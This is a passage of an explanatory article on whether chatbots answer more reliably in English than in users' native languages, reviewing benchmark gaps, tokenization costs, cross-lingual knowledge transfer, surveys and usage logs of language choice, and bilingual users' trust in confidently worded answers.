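# Asking chatbots in English or in one's native language: which answers are more reliable?

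## How the language of a question can change a chatbot's answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept questions in dozens of languages and usually reply in the language of the question. They run on large language models, programs that have learned to predict how a text continues from an enormous amount of text, much of it English. Many people who speak another language ask some of their questions in English, partly because they expect better answers. Whether the answers are better depends on the language, the subject, the model and how well the person knows English.

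Researchers test the expectation with parallel questions, which are the same questions asked in two or more languages. Only the query language, the language in which a person writes to the chatbot, differs. The language gap is the English score minus the score in the other language, usually in percentage points. These scores mostly measure how many answers are correct. Reliability, meaning how far a user can depend on an answer, is broader and includes whether the answer fits the user's situation and indicates how uncertain it is.

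In 2023 there was evidence for preferring English. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust ChatGPT when Your Question is not in English*, asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 50 questions per task in six languages. On common-sense questions it scored 68% in English and between 48% and 58% in French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. On factual questions it scored 96% in both English and French and 94% in German and Spanish (one question fewer out of 50), but only 80% in Japanese and 68% in Chinese. So even then, the title's warning was too broad for factual questions in French, German or Spanish. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) also reported that English instructions could work better even when the text to be processed was in another language. The model behind those scores is now several generations old. The causes of the gaps remain, though developers have reduced some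 of them, more for some languages than for others.

### Text and tokens

Outsiders cannot inspect the training text of commercial models, so the web serves as a rough proxy. English was the content language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, compared with 6.0% for Spanish and 5.9% for German, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, counts pages instead of sites and puts English at about 20%, barely ahead of Chinese at 19%. Neither figure describes what developers keep after filtering the web. By either count, a handful of languages make up a large part of the web, and thousands of others share the rest.

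A high-resource language, such as English, Spanish or Chinese, has a great deal of digital text to train chatbots on, while a low-resource language has little. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of grading languages into six classes, by their Wikipedia articles and their entries in catalogues of language data. English and Spanish are in the top class, Dutch is one class below, and Papiamentu, the creole of Curaçao, is in the second-lowest. Papiamentu has few speakers, but Yoruba is also low-resource despite having tens of millions.

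In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same news and feature articles in 18 languages and asked the same questions about them. All answers were in English, so only the language of the article changed. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with a reference answer, scores were on average 0.078 lower than for the English articles, a drop of about 17%. The drop tended to be larger for languages with less available text, though it was smaller for Swahili than for Portuguese, which has far more text.

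Scarce text in a language also affects how a sentence is split up before a model processes it. A tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, which are often parts of words. Its vocabulary is built from a sample of text, so strings that are frequent in the sample get their own token, while rare ones are split into smaller pieces, down to single bytes for some scripts. English needs about 1.2 tokens per word, while Greek and Maltese need about 3.1, according to a study of European languages quoted in *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026).

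Counting tokens per word is a little unfair to languages with long words, so Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has the same content in every language. With OpenAI's 2024 encoding, which GPT-5 also uses, the Spanish text takes 1.23 times as many tokens as the English, the German 1.28 times, the Yoruba 3.14 times and the Amharic 6.76 times. The better vocabulary in this encoding reduced the ratio for Hindi from 5.41 with the previous encoding, from 2023, to 1.53, but the ratio for Amharic only fell from 9.99 to 6.76.

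Extra tokens raise the price of an answer and use up the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. It is less clear whether they also make answers worse. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy for ten models and five school or professional subjects. In all 50 comparisons, more tokens went with lower accuracy, but the link was statistically significant in only 24. The paper acknowledges that most languages with many tokens per word also have little training text, and da Silva and Eicher found no conclusive link with tokens in their own data. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and found that gaps between languages often shrink once researchers equalise how words are split into tokens and how much real content the training text contains. This suggests that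 much of the difficulty models have with languages such as Amharic or Finnish comes from how the models are designed rather than from anything inherent in the languages.

### Knowledge learned in one language

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on a fact in one language, such as English, helps a model answer questions about it in another, such as Arabic. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and added each one to the training text a set number of times in each language. Then they estimated how much accuracy rises with one more exposure in the language of the question, and how much with one more exposure in the other language, and divided the second figure by the first. A result of 100% would mean that the language of the document makes no difference.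 The result was 0.9% for a small English–Arabic model and 5.9% for a model about twenty times larger, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

To find the cause, the same researchers trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. Differences in grammar, vocabulary and culture could not affect this test, yet facts planted in one copy did not help the model in the other. When the researchers forced each token to share half of its internal representation with the matching token in the other copy, the figure rose to 82.7%. Separate tokens alone are therefore enough to keep knowledge apart, which is a problem for pairs of languages with different scripts.

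Ready-made models do better than these experimental ones. Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters the dates and home towns of fictional people in English and then asked about them in other languages. It answered 47% of the questions correctly in French, 46% in Italian, 28% in Polish, 27% in Chinese and 15% in Japanese. The largest chatbots have many times as many parameters and may well share more knowledge between languages, but these experiments did not test them.

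These findings seem at odds with other research, which finds that models handle meaning in a form that several languages share. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their company, Anthropic, as it supplied the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used largely the same internal features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) in all three languages, including features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite. Features tied to one language appeared mainly in the model's first and last layers. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a fitting synonym in each language. English was still the default language of output. The method gives a satisfying account of only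 about a quarter of the prompts the researchers have tried, so the result shows that languages can share features but not how often they do.

The two findings can both be true. A model learns what "small" means from many thousands of examples in every language, but an obscure company's product range may be described in only one.

Recent studies suggest that it is too simple to say that models "think in English". In 2023 Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT behaved to a substantial degree like someone who translates a question into English, answers it and translates the answer back. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found more English in models' internal states when they used methods that turn the states into words than when they compared the same states with typical patterns for each language. The pull towards English was also weaker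 in models with more multilingual training. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, could identify the language of a sentence from every layer of a small Llama model, including the middle layers that other researchers had considered neutral. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), Japanese and Korean sentences never fully joined the shared middle region. Japanese was also the weakest language in the experiment with fictional people, but the models and tests were different, so the match is only suggestive.

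### Later training and web search

After a model's first training on raw text, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example requests and good responses. This stage remains mostly English, according to Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026). In *English is Not All You Need*, they ran it 220 times with different mixtures of languages, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Compared with English-only training, adding the language of the test brought median accuracy gains of 9.27% in writing commands for other software and 8.4% in school mathematics. Scores in English also rose slightly, so developers would lose little by including more languages, at least on tasks like these. In *Multi-SFT* (2026), a multilingual set of examples also produced a higher average score across languages than the developers' own version of this training in six of nine models.

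Many chatbots can also search the web before they answer. The language of the question can affect which search terms the chatbot chooses, and therefore which pages it finds. A question in Dutch about parking permits may lead it to a Dutch city's own website, while the same question in English may bring up a guide for expatriates or the rules of a city in another country. The answers would then differ even if the model knew every language equally well.

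### Three comparisons that people confuse

Claims that chatbots are "better in English" can refer to any of three comparisons, and a result from one does not apply to the others.

One comparison is between English speakers and speakers of other languages. It matters for fairness because it concerns who gets good service. But a student in Lagos and a retired teacher in Ohio differ in far more than language. They ask about different things, in different detail, and any of these differences may affect the quality of the answers they get.

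A bilingual person choosing which language to type in is comparing the answers they would get by asking about the same need in each language, and that comparison depends partly on their own English. Someone who describes a pain exactly in Italian but vaguely in English may lose more through the vagueness than they gain from the model's stronger English, and they may also misread the English reply.

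Much of the research uses machine-translated questions because they are cheap. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), for instance, covers five leading models in 203 languages with prompts from a translation program. A low score in such a test can reflect a poor translation as well as a weak model. Zhang and colleagues also used machine translation, but they compared all 50 Chinese mathematics questions with the originals and found no errors. Users can also have a native-language question translated into English before the chatbot answers it. They then don't have to write in English, but the answer depends on the quality of the translation.

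Chatbots' scores on some requests can't be compared across languages, because the right response changes with the language. When Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 250 job application letters in Chinese, under 1% closed with the proper Chinese formula, and most used a literal translation of "Sincerely" or "Regards".

### A hundred questions asked twice

The gap between a chatbot's scores in two languages leaves out some information. Suppose someone asks a chatbot the same 100 questions in both English and their native language, and marks every answer.

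| | Right in the native language | Wrong in the native language |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 65 | 25 |
| Wrong in English | 5 | 5 |

The English score is 65 + 25 = 90 and the native-language score is 65 + 5 = 70, so the language gap is 20 points. A person who switches to English for everything gains 25 correct answers and loses 5, and the gap is the difference between the two. The same gap could also come from 20 gains and no losses, in which case switching would never do harm, or from 35 gains and 15 losses, in which case switching would turn a correct answer into a wrong one on about one question in seven. The losses may also be concentrated in one subject. If all five losses in the first example concern local rules, a person who mostly asks about local rules would do better to keep using their native language, even though English scores higher on average.

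A chatbot can be about equally accurate in two languages and still answer different questions correctly in each. In another part of their study, Lasik and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama model about the lives of real people. It answered 52.25% of the questions correctly in English and 52.83% in Italian, and the correct answers in the two languages overlapped by about 90%. This means that out of every 100 questions, the model answered about 47 correctly in both languages, about 5 only in English and about 6 only in Italian. For roughly one question in nine, the language determined whether the answer was correct.

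Some of those differences may arise because a chatbot's answers vary more in its weaker language, even when it has the relevant knowledge. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) argues that earlier research overlooked this possible cause. A chatbot can give different replies to an identical question, and it may be able to answer correctly in Italian but get the answer wrong more often. A user who asks once in each language cannot distinguish this from missing knowledge. Repeating the question helps. Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT each multiple-choice question five times and kept the most frequent answer.

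## The Italian survey: why users choose English or Italian

In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) asked Italian-speaking adults which languages they use with chatbots and invited them to explain their choice. These questions were a small part of a survey about who uses chatbots, what they use them for, and how well they understand them. Of the 1,906 people who took part, 1,533 had used a chatbot in the previous twelve months, most often ChatGPT.

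The survey ran from 23 May to 27 August 2025 and did not use a random sample. The researchers shared the questionnaire on social media, mailing lists, WhatsApp and Telegram, and through newspapers such as *Corriere della Sera*, and encouraged people to pass it on. Any adult with native or near-native Italian could answer. The researchers acknowledge that people with no interest in the technology may have been less inclined to answer.

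### How many use English

Nearly all the chatbot users (95%) said they used Italian, and 52% said they used English. At least 47% must therefore use both, so most of those who use English also use Italian. These are percentages of people, not of questions, so the 52% may include both someone who once asked for a cover letter in English and someone who works in English all day.

In the survey, 56.5% of graduates and 38.2% of non-graduates used English. This raises the overall share, because 73% of the chatbot users surveyed had a degree, compared with about 15% of Italy's population. If only 15% of the users had been graduates, and each group's rate of English use had stayed the same, the overall share would have been about 41%. The researchers adjusted for gender, age and region but not education, which lowered the share from 51.6% to 48.4%. English use was one of the few results that this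 adjustment changed noticeably. No adjustment of this kind can correct for respondents having chosen to take part.

Graduates probably know English better on average, which may explain why they use it more. But they also devoted more of their chatbot activities to work and study (60%, against 44% for non-graduates), and many respondents preferred English for work. The paper reports no measure of how well people knew English, so the published results don't show how much of the difference comes from language skills and how much from people's jobs.

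### What 529 users wrote

About a third of the chatbot users, 529 people, commented on their preferred language. A program grouped comments with similar meanings, and a language model described each group from a sample of its comments. The researchers then checked the groups by hand and merged similar ones.

| Main theme of the comments | Comments | Share of 529 |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the context, often English for work and Italian for personal use | 207 | 39% |
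| Italian, because it is the native language | 95 | 18% |
| The language wanted for the output | 45 | 9% |
| The task, including topic, audience and mood | 32 | 6% |
| More technical information available in English | 27 | 5% |
| Practising English | 26 | 5% |
| Italian, for lack of competence in another language | 26 | 5% |

These groups contain 458 comments in total. The paper does not describe the other 71, which may have been too different from the rest for the program to group.

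Several of the reasons have nothing to do with how good the answers are. The 95 people who preferred Italian because it was their native language wrote about convenience, ease of use, practicality and simplicity. The 45 who chose by output language asked in English when they needed a text in English. Another 26 used the chatbot to practise their English.

The 27 people who mentioned technical information said that more of it is available in English, for programming among other things. This comes closer to a claim about quality because it concerns the material behind the answers, and it is plausible given how much of the web is in English. But these people did not necessarily expect better answers in English on non-technical subjects such as cooking or pensions.

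Twenty-six people had little choice but to use Italian because they lacked competence in another language. According to Savoldi and colleagues, this limitation kept them from using chatbots as they would have liked. They made up only 5% of those who commented, but because so many respondents were graduates, the survey probably understates how common their situation is in Italy.

### Where reliability comes in

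Users associated questions in English with more reliable output, "especially for image generation". This belief appears in only one sentence about the comments, in the description of the largest group, which was about context. The paper does not report how many people held it. Even if all 207 people in the group did, they would be 39% of those who commented and under 14% of all the chatbot users. The real number in that group is probably much lower, since the distinction its members often made was between work and personal use.

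More people may still hold the belief than wrote it down, because the comments were optional and people tend to give the first reason that comes to mind. Someone who wrote "Italian, it's easier" may also think that English works better. Savoldi and colleagues have put the participants' responses online, and if the files include the comments, someone who reads Italian could at least count how many mention reliability.

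The paper's summary of the comments describes users as balancing the convenience of Italian against the "perceived reliability and technical utility of English". This gives reliability more prominence than the published counts can support. Reliability also ranked low in another part of the survey, where 624 people who had replaced other tools with chatbots gave their reasons. Convenience came first with 38%, accuracy had 19% and reliability 8%. However, that question was about chatbots in general, not the choice of language.

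The link was strongest for image generation, which nearly half of the chatbot users had tried. Users can see at once whether an image generator has drawn what they asked for, so they may have had good reason to prefer English for that task. But a wrong answer about a tax deadline looks just like a right one, so experience with images is weak evidence of whether English also gives better factual answers.

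Even with pictures, people can draw the wrong conclusion about which language works better. Someone might ask in Italian for a red bicycle against a yellow wall, get a green bicycle, and then get the right picture after asking again in English. The change of language may have helped, but so may chance or a more careful second description.

The survey did not test any answers, so it cannot show whether the belief was right. Its other results suggest that many users would find it hard to judge. On a scale from −2 to +2, chatbot users rated their ability to recognise errors at 0.42 on average, and those aged 65 or over rated theirs at −0.10. When asked whether they had ever come across errors or bias in a chatbot's output, 39.5% said yes and 24.3% were unsure.

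People who ask in Italian might blame the language for errors that come from the difficulty of the subject. The largest group of comments on errors, 100 out of 334, described invented facts, often about Italian culture, such as historical events or bibliographic details. Six people reported problems in high-stakes matters such as Italian law and tax, including references to nonexistent legal articles. The paper does not say which language they had used. If the subject was the problem, asking again in English might produce the same invented law.

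### Hindi, Spanish and other languages

Italian is a high-resource language, and its speakers may choose differently from people whose languages have less text online. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a study by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, provides some data on other languages. It mainly examines how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, and whether chatbots admit it when asked. The 784 participants lived in 49 countries and came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. They each did the study in one of five languages and reported their primary language and the language in which they use AI.

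The paper's appendix groups these answers by the language people did the study in, which was not always their primary language. Mandarin was the primary language of only 49% of the Mandarin group, and more than half of the group lived in Canada or the UK. So although 30% of this group used AI in Mandarin, that does not mean 30% of Mandarin speakers do.

The published table does not combine the two answers, so the share of primary speakers who used AI in their own language can only be given as a range. In the Spanish group, for example, 98 of 152 people used AI in Spanish, and 23 had a different primary language. If all 23 were among the 98, then 75 of the 129 primary speakers of Spanish (58%) used AI in Spanish. If none of them were, the figure is 98 of 129 (76%). The last column below gives this range for each group.

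| Language of the study | Participants | Primary language is the same | Use AI in it | Possible share of primary speakers who use AI in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 197 | 76% | 96% | 95–100% |
| Spanish | 152 | 85% | 64% | 58–76% |
| French | 142 | 64% | 50% | 22–78% |
| Mandarin | 142 | 49% | 30% | 0–60% |
| Hindi | 151 | 86% | 13% | 0–15% |

Most primary speakers of Spanish in the study used AI in Spanish, while at most 15% of primary speakers of Hindi used it in Hindi. According to the paper, most primary speakers of Hindi used English. For French and Mandarin, the ranges are too wide to tell which language most primary speakers used.

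These participants were not typical of people who speak their languages. In the Hindi group, 91% used AI every day and the median age was 26. Young, frequent users who do paid research online probably know more English than most Hindi speakers. The results also can't be compared directly with the Italian ones (for example, the Spanish group's 64% with the 95% for Italian), because Savoldi and colleagues counted every language that people used, while *REALITYTEST* recorded the main one.

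Records of actual use point to a similar regional difference. According to *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), people in Asia, Oceania and Africa used Microsoft's Copilot in English more than estimates of how many people there know English would suggest. People in Europe and the Americas generally used it in English less than such estimates would suggest.

*REALITYTEST* reports no reasons for people's choices, so the Hindi result may not reflect the quality of the answers. Many universities and offices in India work in English, and some people who speak Hindi all day find it easier to type in English. People could choose English for either reason without ever having compared a chatbot's answers in the two languages.

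### Asking about each reason separately

Researchers could learn more by asking people about each possible reason separately, as the online questionnaire *Factors Influencing the Language Choice Between Chinese and English* does for generative AI. One of its statements is that questions in English yield more accurate and professional answers, especially in science and technology. Others are about feeling more relaxed in Chinese, having course materials in English, noticing which language classmates use, and switching to English for complex tasks. The responses could show whether people who believe English gets better answers use it more, or whether their course materials explain the choice just as well.

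This approach also has a weakness, because some people will agree with a statement that English gives more accurate answers even though they would never have brought it up themselves. It therefore probably overestimates how many people hold the belief, while an open question like the Italian one probably underestimates it. Using both in the same survey would better show how common the belief is and how much it matters to people.

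The chatbot may sometimes influence the choice too. In the study of students in Curaçao and Aruba by Bush and colleagues, the chatbot had to open the conversation in English because everyone would understand it. The students knew they could reply in another language, but people often adapt to the language of whoever they are talking to. Some students may also have avoided languages they didn't expect a chatbot to handle well. The researchers say that why English predominated still needs to be tested, and they suggest varying the opening language in future experiments.

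## Recorded use: Copilot worldwide and students in Aruba and Curaçao

Savoldi and colleagues collected comments on why people choose English or Italian, but people may misremember how often they use each. Conversation records show which language they typed. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Madeleine Daepp of Microsoft Research and Isaac Slaughter of the University of Washington examined 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, between April and September 2024.

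### English use compared with knowledge of English

Daepp and Slaughter randomly chose up to 250 users from each country and up to 20 conversations from each user. They left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, because they wanted to study people who found the chatbot useful enough to return. They also left out countries with fewer than 50 users, to protect privacy. The sample still covered 227 countries and territories. A program that can recognise 1,665 languages identified the language of each conversation.

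For each country, they then compared the share of Copilot users who wrote mostly in English with the share of the population that knows English. For the population share, they used the higher estimate from two sources.

English use was generally below these estimates in Europe and the Americas and above them in Asia, Oceania and Africa. The lower use in Europe and the Americas is unsurprising, since a Dane who knows English well can still ask in Danish.

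Unless the population estimate is wrong, that excess means Copilot must have attracted or kept people who were more likely than their compatriots to know English. Suppose 30% of a country's people know English, but 60% of its Copilot users write mostly in English. People can hardly use a chatbot mainly in English without knowing some, so at least 60% of the users know English, twice the national share.

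Poor answers in the local language could produce this pattern, because people who couldn't switch to English would give up. The minimum of five conversations would strengthen the effect by excluding, for example, someone who tried Copilot twice in Wolof, got useless answers and never came back. This explanation would also fit the lower adoption of AI in countries where low-resource languages prevail. But the pattern could also arise if the first people to try a new chatbot were mostly students and office workers who already used English every day.

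### Use of a language and its test scores

To see whether quality mattered, Daepp and Slaughter compared how often people used each language with how well language models perform in it. They took the scores from *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a test with the same 11,829 difficult multiple-choice questions in each of 29 languages, covering 14 subjects such as law. A Claude model translated the questions from English and two OpenAI models checked the translations. For 15 of the languages, professional translators also rated a sample.

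Daepp and Slaughter averaged the scores of 15 models in each language, then averaged the languages by region:

| Region | Languages | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Americas and Europe | 12 | 64.6% |
| Asia and Oceania | 12 | 58.1% |
| Africa | 5 | 41.3% |

These averages match the published scores if Arabic counts as an African language and Afrikaans as a European one. Arabic scores much higher than the other four African languages (Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof), which average 36.5%.

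People generally used a language less than a hundredth as often as English if its average score was below about 65%. Above that level, use was higher and tended to rise with the score. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

Averaged over the same 15 models, English scores 68.0%, and French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and German all score between 65% and 66%. The other 23 languages fall below the 65% line, although Indonesian is close at 64.6%. The five languages above the line besides English are all large Western European languages with other advantages, including a great deal of text online, so these scores don't establish that people start using their own language once a chatbot is good enough in it.

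Some of these languages are also official in many countries, which affects how many of their users Daepp and Slaughter's sample could include. Japan could contribute at most 250 users, or about 0.5% of the total, however popular Copilot was there, while Spanish could draw on about 20 countries. If half of all users wrote mostly in English, 250 users of Japanese would be less than a hundredth of that number. The paper does not mention any adjustment for this limit, so some languages may look rare mainly because most of their speakers live in one country. The limit can't explain the result for Arabic, which is an official language in more than 20 countries and still had less than a hundredth of the use of English.

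The 65% figure also depends on which models go into the average. One of the 15, the small model InternLM3-8B, scored 0.0% in Czech but between 26% and 29% in Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian. If it had scored 27% in Czech, the Czech average would have been 64.8% instead of 63.0%. Most of the 15 models also came out after September 2024, so they could not have influenced anyone in the sample. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is closer in time to the sample, but it scored higher in Arabic (68.3%) than in English (59.9%) on this test, which is no reason to switch from Arabic to English.

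### Schooling, selection and noisy estimates

Many people may have used English on Copilot because their school or university did. Schoolwork was the most common use in most countries, and especially common in poorer ones. About 58% of all users had at least one conversation about schoolwork, and about 58% of those devoted most of their conversations to it, so about a third of all users used Copilot mainly for schoolwork. In many African and South Asian countries, secondary schools and universities teach largely in English. A student in Ghana who copies a biology question from an English worksheet hasn't judged which language gives better answers. Daepp and Slaughter report purposes and languages separately, so their results do not show how much of the English use was schoolwork.

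More recent records suggest that schoolwork is only part of the explanation. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Brazil who had donated their complete ChatGPT histories. Only about a fifth of the conversations were coursework, and more than half were personal. They also sorted conversations by whether the user mainly wanted information, wanted a task done or was expressing feelings and reflections. The table gives the English share for the last two groups in the three countries where English was the main language. The share for information requests fell between them.

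| Country | Having a task done | Expressing feelings or reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 96% | 85% |
| India | 89% | 69% |
| Pakistan | 87% | 74% |

English was therefore common well beyond homework. Most of the difference between the columns came from the topics discussed. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared conversations on the same topic, the typical gap shrank to 0.8 points, but there were exceptions. In Nigeria, English made up 51% of casual greetings and small talk in the expressive group and 90% in the other two groups.

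These participants did paid tasks online and mostly knew English well, so we cannot infer from them what the average Nigerian or Pakistani would do. The program that identified the language is known to make mistakes with Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters. Schooling may still matter indirectly, since someone who studied in English for ten years may find it natural to type in English about anything.

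Selection alone does not explain the contrast between regions either. Early users in Europe probably also knew more English than their compatriots, yet they used it less than the population figures would allow. Europeans who knew English were more willing to use their own language, perhaps because of the quality of the answers or because their schools and offices already worked in that language. These two explanations are hard to separate, because universities often don't teach in languages that have little text online. Japan, Thailand and Indonesia would help separate them, since most teaching there is in the national language but chatbots' test scores in those languages are below those in the large Western European languages.

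Daepp and Slaughter describe their estimates of English knowledge as noisy. They used the higher of two estimates, which makes excess English use harder to find and so strengthens the result for Asia and Africa. For Europe, the same choice may make people look more reluctant to use English than they were. The estimates also don't specify how much English counts as knowing it, and someone who could not follow a lecture in English may still be able to type a short question.

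The researchers make no claim about what caused the patterns. They suggest that a better test would be to watch what happens when a new model clearly improves in one language. If its speakers then use that language more with chatbots, quality probably matters. South Korea's rise from 25th to 18th in Microsoft's ranking of AI adoption in 2025 doesn't show this, because the ranking measures how many people use AI, whatever language they use. Microsoft attributes the rise partly to better Korean in the leading models, but also to government policies and popular new features.

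### More recent records

Models have improved in many languages since 2024, and their users have changed too. According to OpenAI data reported in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*, more than half of active ChatGPT users on consumer plans now mainly use a language other than English. The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Arabic's high rank contrasts sharply with the Copilot figures, although the chatbot and sampling method also differ.

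OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* counts each user under the language in which they write the most messages. Someone who writes 60% of their messages in Arabic and 40% in English counts only as an Arabic user, so the figures can leave out a lot of switching between languages. They also cannot show whether people in Africa and Asia still use English more than expected, because that requires comparing the figures with how many people there know English.

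Other records show how much the mix of languages depends on who uses a service. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with many different chatbots, and found that 76.3% were in English and only one prompt was in Arabic. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that 89% of the prompts on a French government website where people compare chatbots were in French and 9% were in English. The government built that site to collect French prompts, so its figures do not show that French speakers have lost interest in English.

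### Students who use four languages

In the experiment by Bush and colleagues, the same people reported which language they used in several settings. This helps with the question of selection, because a student's knowledge of English is the same at home, at university and in front of a chatbot. The 42 participants studied at the University of Curaçao and the University of Aruba and took part between April and June 2026. Most of them regularly used three or four languages out of Papiamentu, Dutch, English and Spanish. (Aruba spells its creole differently and calls it Papiamento, but the researchers combined the two.)

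| Setting | Most common main language | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Papiamentu | 74% |
| Friends | Papiamentu | 83% |
| University | Dutch | 60% |
| AI | English | 67% |

The students used English more than any other language only with AI. Their knowledge of English made this possible but doesn't explain why they favored other languages everywhere else. Schooling in English is not a good explanation either. Some university teaching on the islands is in English, but most of the students mainly spoke Dutch at university.

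The researchers suggest that the students may have assumed, correctly, that chatbots work best in English. That would be a good reason to avoid Papiamentu but a weaker one to avoid Dutch, which most of the students already used for their studies. Habit may also matter, because so much software is in English. The students also answered this question after two conversations that the chatbot had opened in English, which may have influenced some of them.

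### From university life to food

Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, the first about their studies and career plans and the second about local food and traditions. The chatbot opened in English, then replied in whatever language the student had just used. The researchers expected more Dutch and English in the first conversation, and more Papiamentu and Spanish in the second. Eighteen students talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 24 to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

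A comparison group of 20 international students at a medical school in Curaçao, which teaches only in English, followed the same procedure with GPT-5.5. The table shows the average share of each student's messages in the languages named. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the topic had no effect. The researchers adjusted these values upwards because running several tests makes a chance result more likely, and they counted values below 0.05 as significant.

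| Group | Languages | University conversation | Culture conversation | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 students | Dutch and English | 78.1% | 67.4% | 0.056 |
| All 42 students | Papiamentu and Spanish | 14.9% | 23.6% | 0.081 |
| GPT (18) | Dutch and English | 91.9% | 71.9% | 0.043 |
| GPT (18) | Papiamentu and Spanish | 2.8% | 22.4% | 0.043 |
| Llama (24) | Dutch and English | 67.7% | 64.0% | 1.000 |
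| Llama (24) | Papiamentu and Spanish | 23.9% | 24.5% | 1.000 |
| Comparison group (20) | English | 99.0% | 87.1% | 0.004 |
| Comparison group (20) | Other languages | 0.9% | 12.9% | 0.078 |

The 42 students as a whole changed languages in the expected direction, but neither result was significant after the correction, while both results for the GPT group were. The researchers had planned only the tests on all the students and describe the separate tests for each model as exploratory, so the GPT results are weaker evidence than significant results on the planned tests would have been.

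These results also don't show that GPT encouraged students to use Papiamentu, because the researchers did not assign students to the models at random. Each student used whichever model was available in their session, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Both groups wrote a similar share of their messages in Papiamentu or Spanish in the culture conversation (22.4% and 24.5%). They differed mainly in the university conversation, where the GPT group used hardly any of either language.

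In the comparison group, the fall in English was statistically significant but the rise in other languages was not. This is odd because the two shares add up to almost exactly 100% in both conversations, so the tests should have given nearly the same result. Thirteen of the 20 students used a language other than English in the culture conversation, compared with two in the university conversation. The other languages included Urdu, Punjabi and Spanish.

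The order of the conversations is another problem. The conversation about culture always came second, after the students had seen that the chatbot would switch languages when they did. They may have switched more for that reason than because of the topic. The topic could also have affected the count because the chatbot asked about popular dishes, and a student might reply with only the name of one. The paper gives no rule for deciding which language such a reply is in.

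The English opening probably raised the share of English in both conversations, which would distort the overall share more than the change between topics. The sample is also small, and 22 of the 64 students who began the first conversation did not finish the study. If the change is real, these students use more Papiamentu when they talk about their own culture, even though it is probably the weakest of their four languages for a chatbot.

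### What the students believed about performance

Students who rated themselves as more familiar with AI switched languages less often, by about 1.3 switches over the two conversations for each extra point on a five-point scale. Bush and colleagues suggest that frequent users may have learned that English gives better results. But the analysis included only 35 students, and it counted switches between any languages, so few switches don't show that a student kept to English rather than, say, Dutch.

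The survey asked students how often they switch languages because they believe the chatbot performs better in certain languages, and how often they switch when it responds poorly. The paper does not report a result for either question alone. It gives only the average of seven items about switching, which was 2.91 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The other items cover things like forgetting a word or mixing languages within a message, so the average doesn't show how often students switch because they expect a better reply. The researchers already have the answers that would show this and could publish them.

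## How far bilingual users trust answers in each language

Bilingual users can easily notice a chatbot's clumsy wording in one language, but factual errors are harder to spot. In *Intergenerational AI Literacy in Korean Immigrant Families* (2025), teenagers preferred to use AI in English, partly because they thought it was more accurate. One called Korean a "backup language", and another said that Korean answers didn't make sense. These findings come from interviews, and some of the teenagers may have been reacting more to awkward Korean than to factual errors.

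Two experiments looked at bilingual people's behavior, which is better evidence of trust than what they say. One tested how they respond to confident and hesitant wording in each language, and the other tested whether using an AI assistant in Spanish affects how much they later use it in English.

### Wrong answers in confident words

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) first measured how often models were wrong while sounding certain. They put 7,494 multiple-choice questions to three models from 2024 (GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1) in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Examples in the prompt showed the models how to add a phrase such as "It must be" or "It might be" to each answer. People fluent in each language sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty, and a program trained on their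 ratings sorted Llama's.

When GPT-4o worded an answer confidently, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, 15–16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. Its confidently worded answers were still slightly more accurate than its more hesitant ones, while the Llama models were about equally accurate either way. The smaller Llama model was wrong in 38% of its confident answers in English and 77% in German.

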